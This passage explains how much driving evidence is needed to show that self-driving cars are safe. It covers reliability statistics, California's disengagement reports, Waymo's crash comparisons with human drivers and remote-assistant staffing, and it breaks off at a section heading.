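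Company records could show whether requests for help are becoming rarer and whether the answers are getting worse. But all seven companies that Senator Markey questioned in February 2026 refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

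## How much operation without failure proves

Even with complete company records, a system can be safe enough before anyone can know that it is. Safety depends on how often the cars will fail, and estimating that rate depends largely on how far they have already driven. For harms as rare as road deaths, the necessary driving takes so long that a company usually has to remove the safety driver before completing it.

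### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a failure is e^(−λ*n*), which equals 5% when λ*n* is ln 20, or almost exactly 3. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a run of *n* miles without a failure would have had less than a 5% chance. So *n* failure-free miles support a failure rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, and statisticians call this the rule of three.

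*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to US road deaths, which occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Most safe fleets would need to drive more than 275 million miles. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death, and a fleet with a tenth of the human rate would still have at least one death about one time in four. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

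### Showing that cars beat human drivers

A clean run only shows that a fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. Measuring its death rate, or showing an improvement, takes much more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated the mileage for three kinds of harm:

| What the driving would show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
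| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row gives a fleet whose death rate really is 20% lower an 80% chance of proving it. If the improvement were only 5%, proving it would take 215 billion miles. A fleet that halved the death rate would need about 1.8 billion miles, by an exact version of the same test.

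Waymo's fleet had driven about 200 million driverless miles by February 2026 and was adding four million a week. That total exceeds every figure in the injury and crash columns, so a comparison is possible, although the result depends on how many crashes the cars had. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in early summer and been well beyond that by December, but 275 million miles are enough only if nobody died. The fleet was still far from the billions of miles needed to measure its death rate or prove a 20% improvement.

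Tesla's supervised miles passed 8.8 billion by spring 2026 and would have passed 11 billion soon afterwards. But these miles measure the safety of the driver and the software together, so they can't show how often the software alone would have killed someone.

The result also depends on which human drivers the fleet is compared with. Kalra and Paddock used national averages because they were considering cars that could drive anywhere, and they say that a more limited system needs a different comparison. The death rate from human driving changes over time (it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994), so a fleet could pass the test against one year's drivers and fail it against a later year's.

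On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones objected that the estimate of 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles assumed only 100 cars. He pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would need 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify letting cars operate on a large scale in the first place. A large fleet can show afterwards that the decision was right, but its passengers and other road users bear the risk until then. Aviation regulators face the same difficulty because they have to judge a new airliner type before it has a service record, even though most types prove safe.

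### Even odds after a clean run

The probability that a fleet is safe depends partly on what one had reason to believe before the driving began, so the rule of three can't provide it. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini addressed this with Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior belief and updates it as evidence arrives. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about a program and considers every failure rate equally plausible.

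After a time *t*₀ without failure, the observer's belief in each rate λ is proportional to e^(−λ*t*₀), so high rates have become implausible. The chance of surviving a further time *t* at a given rate is e^(−λ*t*). Averaging this over the observer's updated beliefs gives

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another thousand. The same formula works for miles. After 100 million miles without a death, this observer would give a fleet a 99% chance of driving the next million without one, a 91% chance for the next 10 million and a 50% chance for the next 100 million.

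The result depends on how one represents ignorance of the failure rate. Another standard choice, which gives low rates more weight, raises the 50% to 71%. Littlewood and Strigini consider such differences minor, because critical systems often need to be several orders of magnitude more reliable than any feasible test could show. If a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours and engineers can test it for only a thousand, they must essentially have believed it was that reliable before testing it.

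Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail on average once every 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

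Butler and Finelli then asked whether correction could shorten the test. In an earlier experiment, engineers had cut one program's chance of failing on a given input from 98% to 0.08% by removing bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years of running. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

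Cars have a much lower standard to meet. At 25 miles per hour, the US death rate amounts to one death every 3.7 million hours of driving, so the flight standard is about 2,700 times stricter. A large fleet can therefore drive enough hours to show whether it matches human drivers. It can't drive enough to show that it is as reliable as Butler and Finelli's flight system, because 10 billion hours of driving would take about 1,200 years at four million miles a week.

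### Starting with other evidence

Developers have evidence about a car from design and testing before they try it on the road. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, argue that earlier calculations ignored this evidence. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a limited prior belief about the failure rate. Many distributions of possible failure rates fit that belief, and the method uses whichever leads to the least favourable conclusion. This prevents a developer from gaining confidence through a convenient assumption about the rest of the distribution.

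Suppose a developer is 90% confident, before any road testing, that its cars' death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate *p*. In the worst case, the 90% lies at exactly *p*/10, and the other 10% lies just above *p*, where unsafe cars have the best chance of a clean run. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the cars are safer than human drivers are

(0.9/0.1) × e^(0.9*pn*)

The starting odds of 9 to 1 have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes 76 million miles. Other starting beliefs give very different answers:

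| Confidence before the road test that the death rate is at most *p*/10 | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is below *p* |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |
| 95% | None |

The driving required is well below 275 million miles when the earlier evidence is strong, but it can exceed that figure when the evidence is weak, because the method uses the most pessimistic assumption wherever the developer has not justified a better one.

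The table also shows how much depends on the starting figure. If a developer claims 90% when the evidence supports only 50%, 76 million clean miles justify 68% confidence in the cars, not 95%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) says that prior knowledge helps substantially if the design supports strong expectations of safety. Those expectations are hard to justify for a car that relies on machine learning, because most of the established ways of gaining such assurance can't be used on learned software.

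Simulation can supply some of the earlier evidence. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini note that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the program that judges the results are correct, rather than whether the test is long enough. They also say that the limit on what anyone can prove depends on the system and the evidence available, and reject the common belief that they had set a fixed limit.

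### New software and old miles

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but a correction loop keeps changing it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test evidence for a reliability claim must come from the version of the software the claim covers, and that every version needs some driving on the road. Each fix may make the cars safer, but it leaves the developer with less direct evidence about the cars now in use.

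Waymo filed recalls to change its software in December 2025, June 2026 and November 2026. Even if it had changed nothing else, each version would have lasted only about half a year. At four million miles a week, a version would drive about 104 million miles in that time. If nobody died, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its death rate at 2.9 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Injuries are common enough for a faster test. If a version had half the human injury rate, Waymo would have a good chance of proving it within about 25 million miles, or six weeks.

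Counting the old miles as evidence for updated software is hard to justify, even when the update changes only a small part of it, because nobody has a reliable measure of how similar two versions are. In conventional engineering, a manufacturer can replace a weak part, test the new one and reasonably conclude that the whole machine has improved. Littlewood and Strigini accept this argument when the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways, but software often fails this condition. Retraining a neural network is even harder to treat as a small change, because it can alter behaviour in situations unrelated to the fix.

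A company could also point to its record of good updates. If all *n* earlier updates met the required standard, an observer who began with no opinion would give the next one a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of meeting it. After ten good updates, that probability is 11/12, or about 92%. This calculation assumes that the updates are comparable and that someone established that each earlier one was good. Waymo's repeated school-bus and freeway failures make this hard to take for granted.

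A more careful way to apply old evidence to a new version is to subtract the doubt that each change adds. Suppose engineers are 95% confident that the old version meets the standard and 98% confident that an update has not made it worse. They can then be at least 93% confident that the new version meets the standard. After ten such updates with no further driving, this minimum would fall to 75%. More driving or better testing before each release can restore the lost confidence. Strigini says that he and his colleagues have worked on formal methods that account for changes in a car or its use, but that strong claims remain hard to prove.

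Freezing the software would keep the old evidence valid, but it is a poor choice as long as fixes clearly help. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that the reliability of some large systems levels off after a long history of fixes, because a further fix is as likely to do harm as good. A developer might then gain more by leaving the software alone and collecting evidence.

### Knowing that the last failure has happened

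A company can dismiss its engineers for good only if it knows that no failure worth fixing remains. Under ideal correction, it can know this if it knows in advance that there are at most *N* types of failure and that each occurs at least once every *L* miles on average. The chance that any type is still hidden after *t* miles is then at most *N*e^(−*t*/*L*). With 100 types and an *L* of 100 million miles, the company can be 95% confident after 760 million miles that no type remains hidden.

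If the company knows only that the number of failure types is finite, it can be sure there will be a last failure, but no rule for announcing it can be reliable. However long the company waits without a failure, another system could have one more failure type, so rare that it would almost certainly not have appeared by then. The two systems would then have the same record, so the company would make the same announcement for both and be wrong about the second.

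Wu and Santhanam give the general version of this distinction. Suppose the worlds a learner might be in are sorted into groups, each containing the one before, so that every world is eventually included. Suppose also that for each group and any chosen confidence level, there is a deadline after which a learner who knew the group would probably make no more errors. Then a learner who doesn't know the group can still keep its total number of errors finite. It uses the method for one group until it errs, then moves on to another, returning to each as needed. To know that its errors are over, the learner must also be able to tell from the data which group it is in. They prove that this extra condition is necessary and sufficient when the observations are independent and come from one fixed source.

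In one of their examples, an insurer must keep naming a sum that the next loss will not exceed. The insurer can keep its errors finite in number if the possible loss distributions fall into a list of groups, each with a common limit on how heavy the tails can be. To know when it has made its last error, the insurer must also be able to tell from past losses which group the true distribution belongs to. If a distribution with a much heavier tail could have produced almost the same losses, the insurer can never be sure that it has made its last error.

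A learner that may keep making errors at a low rate has much better prospects. Wu and Santhanam consider one that gives yes-or-no answers and only needs to bring its error rate below a chosen limit, such as one in a million. They prove that it can do this for essentially any rule connecting situations to right answers, and can signal at any chosen confidence level when it has succeeded. The learner can work through a list of candidate rules that includes one arbitrarily close to any possible rule, testing each on fresh examples. The tests become stricter along the list, so that the chances of wrongly accepting a bad rule add up to no more than, say, 5%.

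A developer can therefore hope to know that its failure rate is below an accepted bar even when it can never know that failures have ended. The proof sets no limit on how many examples this might take, and it assumes that the learner always learns the right answer afterwards and that situations keep coming from the same source. On real roads, where traffic changes and some failures go unnoticed, a company would have to keep checking after making the announcement.

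## What the disengagement records show

For a decade, California made companies report takeovers by safety drivers, which are far more common than serious crashes. In 2020, Claims Journal called the yearly totals the only standardized public measure of self-driving technology in the United States. They are an imperfect test of whether cars are coming to need their safety drivers less, because companies largely decided for themselves which takeovers to count, and the totals leave out most of the driving that Waymo now does.

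### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies to report only technology failures and takeovers needed for safety. Each yearly report covered December to November. For each event, the company gave the type of road, who had ended autonomous mode, and a plain description of the cause. The company also reported how many autonomous miles each car had driven each month.

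Whether safety required a takeover is a matter of judgement. The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) explains that when a simulation showed the car would have coped by itself, some companies might report the takeover and others might not. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), the consultant Brad Templeton writes that such a simulation can show that the driver was overcautious, that the car was about to drift harmlessly out of its lane, or that it was about to kill someone. The yearly total counts every reported event equally, regardless of severity.

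Suppose safety drivers take over 500 times in a million miles, and simulations show that 400 of the takeovers were unnecessary. A company that counts all 500 would report one disengagement every 2,000 miles. If it counted only the 100 necessary ones, it would report one every 10,000 miles with the same software.

Even California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collected the disengagement reports, described the reporting rule as broader than it was. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for abolishing the rule describes it as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones.

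Companies also did not have to report all their driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) lists the exclusions, including simulation, private roads, other states and systems below Level 3. Tesla could therefore report no testing in 2020 while it developed a system classed as Level 2. The largest exclusion for Waymo is driving under a deployment permit, which lets a company offer a commercial service.

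The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, or about 22 million a year. Its disengagement figure for 2025 covers 3.3 million miles. By February 2026, Waymo's driverless fleet was driving more than 3.3 million miles a week nationwide.

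This exclusion also changes which kinds of driving the record covers. When a company trusts its cars in an area, it can remove the safety drivers and start a commercial service, and the record no longer includes those miles. Supervised testing continues where the company is less sure, such as in a new area or with a new vehicle. The reported disengagement rate can therefore get worse because the cars have become good enough to drive unsupervised elsewhere.

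### Waymo's record from 2015 to 2025

Seven manufacturers, including Google, had to submit their first disengagement reports to California in January 2016, according to ITS International's *Autonomous car data released* (2016). The table uses figures from the companies' filings. Several appear in Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, in Automotive Testing Technology International and in Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company. The 2025 figures come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers*, which also reports that Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, did better in 2025 than in 2024, so their 2024 figures must have been lower.

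| Reporting year | Waymo miles | Waymo disengagements | Waymo miles per disengagement | Cruise miles per disengagement | Zoox miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (first report) | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 | – | – |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 | – | – |
| 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 | – | – |
| 2018 | 1.27 million | 114 | About 11,000 | About 5,200 | About 1,900 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,219 | 12,221 | 1,596 |
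| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 | 28,520 | 1,627 |
| 2021 | 2.33 million | 292 | About 8,000 | About 42,000 | About 7,400 |
| 2022 | 2.90 million | 170 | About 17,000 | About 96,000 | About 26,000 |
| 2023 | 3.67 million | 212 | 17,311 | None reported | 177,602 |
| 2024 | – | – | Below 19,234 | – | Below 60,682 |
| 2025 | 3.35 million | 174 | 19,234 | – | 60,682 |

Waymo's miles per disengagement rose about tenfold between the first report and 2019, or one nine in about four years in Karpathy's terms. From 2019 to 2025, the figure rose by only 45%, or about a sixth of a nine in six years. It peaked in 2020, fell by almost three-quarters in 2021, and was still well below the peak in 2025.

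These figures also depend on which miles are counted. Waymo's 17,311 for 2023 includes only miles with a safety driver. Its cars also drove 1.19 million test miles with nobody at the wheel that year, and including those would raise the figure to about 22,900.

### Why the figures go up and down

The peak in 2020 may have been partly luck. Waymo had only 21 disengagements that year, so its true rate could have been anywhere from one every 19,600 miles to one every 48,400, assuming independent events. That range slightly overlaps the equivalent one for 2025, which is 16,600 to 22,400 miles. Luck alone doesn't explain the drop in 2021, because that year's 292 disengagements give a range of about 7,100 to 9,000 miles.

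Zoox's best figure, 177,602 miles per disengagement in 2023, is even less certain because it is based on only four disengagements. That count is compatible with a true rate of one every 69,000 to 652,000 miles. The 2025 figure, 60,682 miles, is based on 20 disengagements and is compatible with one every 39,000 to 99,000. The true decline could have been much smaller than the reported one.

A move to harder roads could plausibly explain Waymo's drop in 2021, when it began carrying members of the public in San Francisco. Claims Journal notes that safety drivers intervene more often in congested cities than on highways. Suppose a company's cars disengage once every 30,000 miles in the suburbs and once every 5,000 miles in the city. If better software halves both rates the next year, but the company moves most of its testing to the city, its overall disengagement rate could still rise.

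| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban miles per disengagement | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| City miles per disengagement | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of miles in the city | 20% | 90% |
| Disengagements per million miles | 67 | 92 |
| Overall miles per disengagement | 15,000 | 10,900 |

The cars have become twice as reliable on both kinds of road, but the published figure is 27% worse. Raising the city share to just 60% would have cancelled the improvement. If the company returned to a 20% city share in the third year without changing the software, the published figure would rise to 30,000.

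An outsider can't correct for this using the California reports. They give the type of road for each disengagement but not the miles driven on each type, so they can't be used to calculate separate rates for streets and freeways.

Regulation can also change the mix of roads. Under the freeway ban reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026), all of Waymo's freeway driving in the state is supervised. This could raise the freeway share of its supervised miles and make its test results look better.

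A new vehicle can have a similar effect. Nuro, which makes self-driving technology, fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. It had 244 disengagements in 2025, too many for the drop to be due to chance. The company was preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the car maker Lucid at the time, which might explain the decline. Consumer Watchdog, which campaigns for stricter rules, instead treats it as a sign that the technology isn't ready.

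Apple's cars went from about one mile per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019. A hundredfold improvement in one year is more likely to come from a change in how Apple counted disengagements than from better software.

Apple may also be an example of a real stall. It had one disengagement every 145 miles in 2020. In 2023, it drove 24 times as far and had one every 142 miles. These figures show no progress, though harder tests could have hidden some.

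Safety drivers' behaviour also affects the number of miles per disengagement. Drivers started 191 of Waymo's 212 disengagements in 2023, and the system started the rest. If drivers became less attentive as the cars improved, as Bainbridge's work suggests they might, they would take over less often and the figure would rise. Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that measuring companies by disengagements could also make drivers reluctant to switch the system on. Both effects would make the cars look better than they were.

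Cruise's record shows that a low disengagement rate can be misleading. The company reported no disengagements in 583,624 supervised miles in 2023. By the rule of three, that would support a rate below one every 195,000 miles. But on October 2 of that year, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and the company never regained permission to drive without a person in the car.

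The Robot Report found it unclear why Cruise had reported no disengagements. Even an accurate count of zero would have provided little information about this crash, because safety drivers seldom encounter such an event during testing, and one who did would probably have kept the car from moving again.

### What statistical studies found

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, examined 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents over 1,116,605 miles, from the first two rounds of reports. They classified the reported causes and attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems that perceive the surroundings and decide what to do. This fits the view that learned software is the main obstacle, although the classification depends on the companies' own brief descriptions.

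Their data also show why pooling records from different companies can be misleading. Together, the cars averaged one disengagement every 210 miles, but that figure describes neither Google nor the other companies. Google drove about 95% of the miles and had only 9% of the disengagements, so it averaged one every 2,280 miles. The other companies averaged one every 12 miles.

In *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (2018), Favarò, Eurich and Nader studied the reports from 2014 to 2017. Their mainly descriptive analysis compared how often each company's cars disengaged, how far they drove between events and what triggered them. They also identified several shortcomings in California's reporting rules and concluded that the state needed to improve them.

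Min, Hong and colleagues (2022) applied reliability growth models to the dates of individual disengagements at Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Pony.ai, another robotaxi company. Their *Reliability analysis of artificial intelligence systems using recurrent events data from autonomous vehicles* covers testing from December 2017 to November 2019 and compares standard software reliability curves with a flexible curve that follows the data more closely.

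The standard curves differ in the long run. In the Gompertz model, the total number of disengagements approaches a limit, so they eventually stop. In the Musa–Okumoto model, the total keeps growing, but ever more slowly. Two years of data can't show which is right, because both curves can look much the same over so short a period. Between those two years, Cruise's miles per disengagement more than doubled, Waymo's rose by about a fifth and Zoox's fell.

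Waymo's longer record allows a rough version of the same test. On a log-log plot like Duane's, its total disengagements against total supervised miles in California lie close to a straight line from the first report to 2020, with a slope of about 0.34. At that slope, cutting the disengagement rate tenfold takes about 33 times as many miles. There is no sign of a floor in the rate in those years.

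After 2020, the points rise above the line. Extending the line to 2023 predicts one disengagement every 33,000 miles, but Waymo reported one every 17,311, so a forecast made this way in 2020 would have been too optimistic by a factor of almost two. An analyst who looked only at 2021 would have wrongly concluded that the cars were getting steadily worse.

Neither the straight line nor the break shows Waymo's tail exponent. Supervised miles in California are a poor measure of how much the company had learned, because it was also learning from simulation and from driving in other states. The line also combines different vehicles, roads and software. In 2021, Crowe quoted Waymo as objecting that, because its tests vary in these ways, the yearly rate "simply can't be predictive of real world performance." Waymo had an interest in playing down a public measure of its failures, but it made this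 argument in a year when it led the table.

The record is good evidence that correction worked in Waymo's early years. A tenfold improvement over four years is too large to be chance, and a move to easier roads probably doesn't explain all of it. The later figures are much weaker evidence of a stall, because the company was moving its easier driving out of the record. A stall is still possible, since either harder tests or slower progress would produce the same totals.

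Disengagement figures can't show that a car needs no human help. A car with nobody at the wheel can't hand control to a safety driver, so its requests to remote assistants and calls for a field crew have to be counted separately.

### What replaces the reports

On April 28, 2026, California adopted rules that abolish disengagement reports (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026), so the series ends with 2025. The DMV accepted the industry's argument that safety drivers often take over for routine reasons that have little to do with safety.

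The new rules require companies to report a takeover only when the driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or loss of performance that prevents the system from driving reliably. Companies must also report hard braking during tests on faster roads. The reports are monthly, and the requirement begins 120 days after the rules take effect, in late August 2026 at the earliest. The old reports stopped at the end of November 2025, which appears to leave a gap of about nine months.

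The new definition should remove many harmless takeovers, but companies still have to judge what counts. If a car misreads a stopped school bus's signals and is about to drive past it, every component may be working as designed, so one company might call that a system failure and another might not. A January draft of the rules (California DMV, 2026) did close one loophole by requiring companies to report system failures whatever their simulations predicted.

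A more important change for measuring convergence is that companies must report when a driverless car becomes immobilized, including during commercial service. The California State Assembly describes this as a stop in an active traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, in person or remotely. Each report must include how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. If companies report consistently, these counts will show whether driverless cars need field crews less often per mile.

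The new reports will not show how often cars need remote assistance. If a remote assistant answers a car's question and the car then drives away by itself, the stop doesn't count as an immobilization. During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times. Many of those stops might not appear in the new reports, because the cars could continue once they had an answer.

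The DMV had earlier proposed expanding disengagement reports instead of abolishing them. Companies would have had to report every month, choose causes from a fixed list and state which software version was running. The version number would have helped outsiders check whether a failure returned after a fix. The industry opposed the expansion, and the DMV dropped it. The replacement reports on system failures require a date, a place and a cause, but the January draft did not require a software version.

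## Driverless fleets: crash rates and the human help that remains

The best evidence that a human role can disappear comes from driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo's safety data, they had far fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But the cars had help from remote assistants who advise them, so these crash rates support removing the safety driver but can't show that the assistants could be removed too.

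### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo counts its crashes using the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and includes them regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, and adds them to the human total.

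| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges allow only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes and treat the human figures as exact. The first row is the most sensitive to reclassified crashes, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once a police report confirms the injury, and otherwise lists it as "unknown". Three more confirmed cases would double the count and lower the reduction to 90%.

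The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. From federal crash reports, its researchers counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate of these crashes 68% below the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes 81% below. Allowing for chance, the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The result varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

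The human benchmark is the easiest part of Waymo's comparison to challenge. It is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, almost as high as the rate of 4.06 for police-reportable crashes of every kind that IIHS found for human drivers, according to Electrek. Waymo's adjustments for dense districts and unreported crashes are reasonable, but they raise the human crash rate. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

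Empty cars also make driverless crashes seem less severe, because they have nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. Among the more severe crashes from 2021 to 2024, someone was hurt in 44% of those with a passenger aboard but only 14% of those without. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. The problem persists. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger.

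As a rough estimate, Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to about 72% if injuries had been as common in all its crashes as in Jang's crashes with a passenger, and to 59% if the adjustment for unreported crashes were also removed. Waymo notes that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its cars' airbags deployed 95% less often than those of human-driven cars. The advantage is therefore too large for either problem to account for all of it, though its exact size is uncertain.

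The comparison also has limits. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the five cities gets much snow. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it is easier than beating a careful driver. Nobody knows how many miles careful drivers cover, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them. The closest substitute is a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than drivers of recent car models.

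### Whether the rate fell as the miles grew

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers without becoming any safer over time. Waymo's published reductions in serious crashes are calculated from totals since the service began, so they obscure any recent change. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported a reduction of 85% at 56 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% at 220 million. The latest figure is 95%. Subtracting the totals for December 2025, which Waymo published in an earlier edition, from the latest totals isolates the newest miles.

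| Crash outcome | First 170.7 million miles | Next 100.6 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 (0.02 per million) | 0 |
| Any reported injury | 122 (0.71 per million) | 61 (0.61 per million) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 48 (0.28 per million) | 32 (0.32 per million) |

Per mile, injury crashes fell 15% and airbag crashes rose 13%, but chance could easily explain both changes. The human benchmark for the newer miles is also about 9% lower, which suggests that the cars were driving on slightly safer roads. The cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the earlier miles and 83% fewer in the newer ones. Even if the rate of serious crashes had stayed the same, there would have been a 17% chance of seeing none in the newer miles. Police reports are also most likely to be missing for recent crashes.

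An earlier comparison, which Jang cites, found that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 7.1 million miles. The reduction is almost the same after 38 times as many miles. The methods and cities differ, but the results show no sign of the tenfold improvements that Karpathy called nines.

Part of the explanation is probably that other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 for human drivers, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, so preventing every other kind would reduce the total by only about half.

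In most of these crashes, another driver probably ran into the Waymo. Jang studied the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars from all companies, most of them Waymo's, and found that the driverless car was hit about eight times for every time it hit someone else. Human drivers as a group rear-end others as often as they are rear-ended.

Correction can still help a little, because a car that is hit from behind may have contributed to the crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo in Phoenix that braked and changed lanes when a dog entered the road. Another vehicle then hit the Waymo from behind. Smoother braking might have prevented the crash. But a fleet's crash rate may level off because of other people's driving, even as its own mistakes become rarer. The crash rate, whether flat or low, is therefore weak evidence of whether correction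 is still working.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that an assistant was on duty. It also gave 400,000 rides a week, so assistants were on duty for an average of less than two minutes per ride, whereas a taxi driver is needed for the whole ride.

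None of these figures shows how often the cars request help, because assistants spend part of their shifts waiting. If each answer takes 30 seconds and assistants are busy half the time, each assistant would answer 60 requests an hour, or one for every 5.7 miles the fleet drives. If an answer takes two minutes and assistants are busy a tenth of the time, the rate would be one request every 113 miles. The same 70 people could handle either rate. A cautious company would also keep spare staff for surges like the one during the San Francisco power cut.

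Even if the assistants never paused, staffing would limit the fleet to one minute of human attention for every 5.7 miles it drove. Fewer staff per mile would lower that limit, but the drop in staffing could come from quicker answers or longer waits as well as from fewer requests.

Cruise disclosed more in November 2023, shortly after it stopped running driverless cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote on the forum Hacker News that people were assisting the cars 2% to 4% of the time in complex city driving. The company told CNBC that a car began an assistance session every four or five miles, and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. By those figures, an assistant was busy for between 30% and 80% of a shift.

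Waymo has 43 cars per assistant, two to three times Cruise's ratio, but that figure includes parked cars. If the cars in motion averaged 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 would be moving at once, or 23 per assistant, which is close to Cruise's ratio. Waymo's staffing would also be compatible with Cruise's rate of one request every 4.5 miles. Each assistant would then get about 76 requests an hour and have 47 seconds for each, which is feasible if most are quick.

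Driverless fleets also still need field crews. In federal reports of 2,450 crashes between 2021 and 2026, Jang counted 791 in which only the self-driving car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. Companies send someone to collect a car that can't resume driving by itself, even after a minor collision that a human driver could have driven away from. Damage can't explain the difference, since the self-driving car is usually stationary when the other vehicle hits it.

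### Why companies withhold the rate of requests

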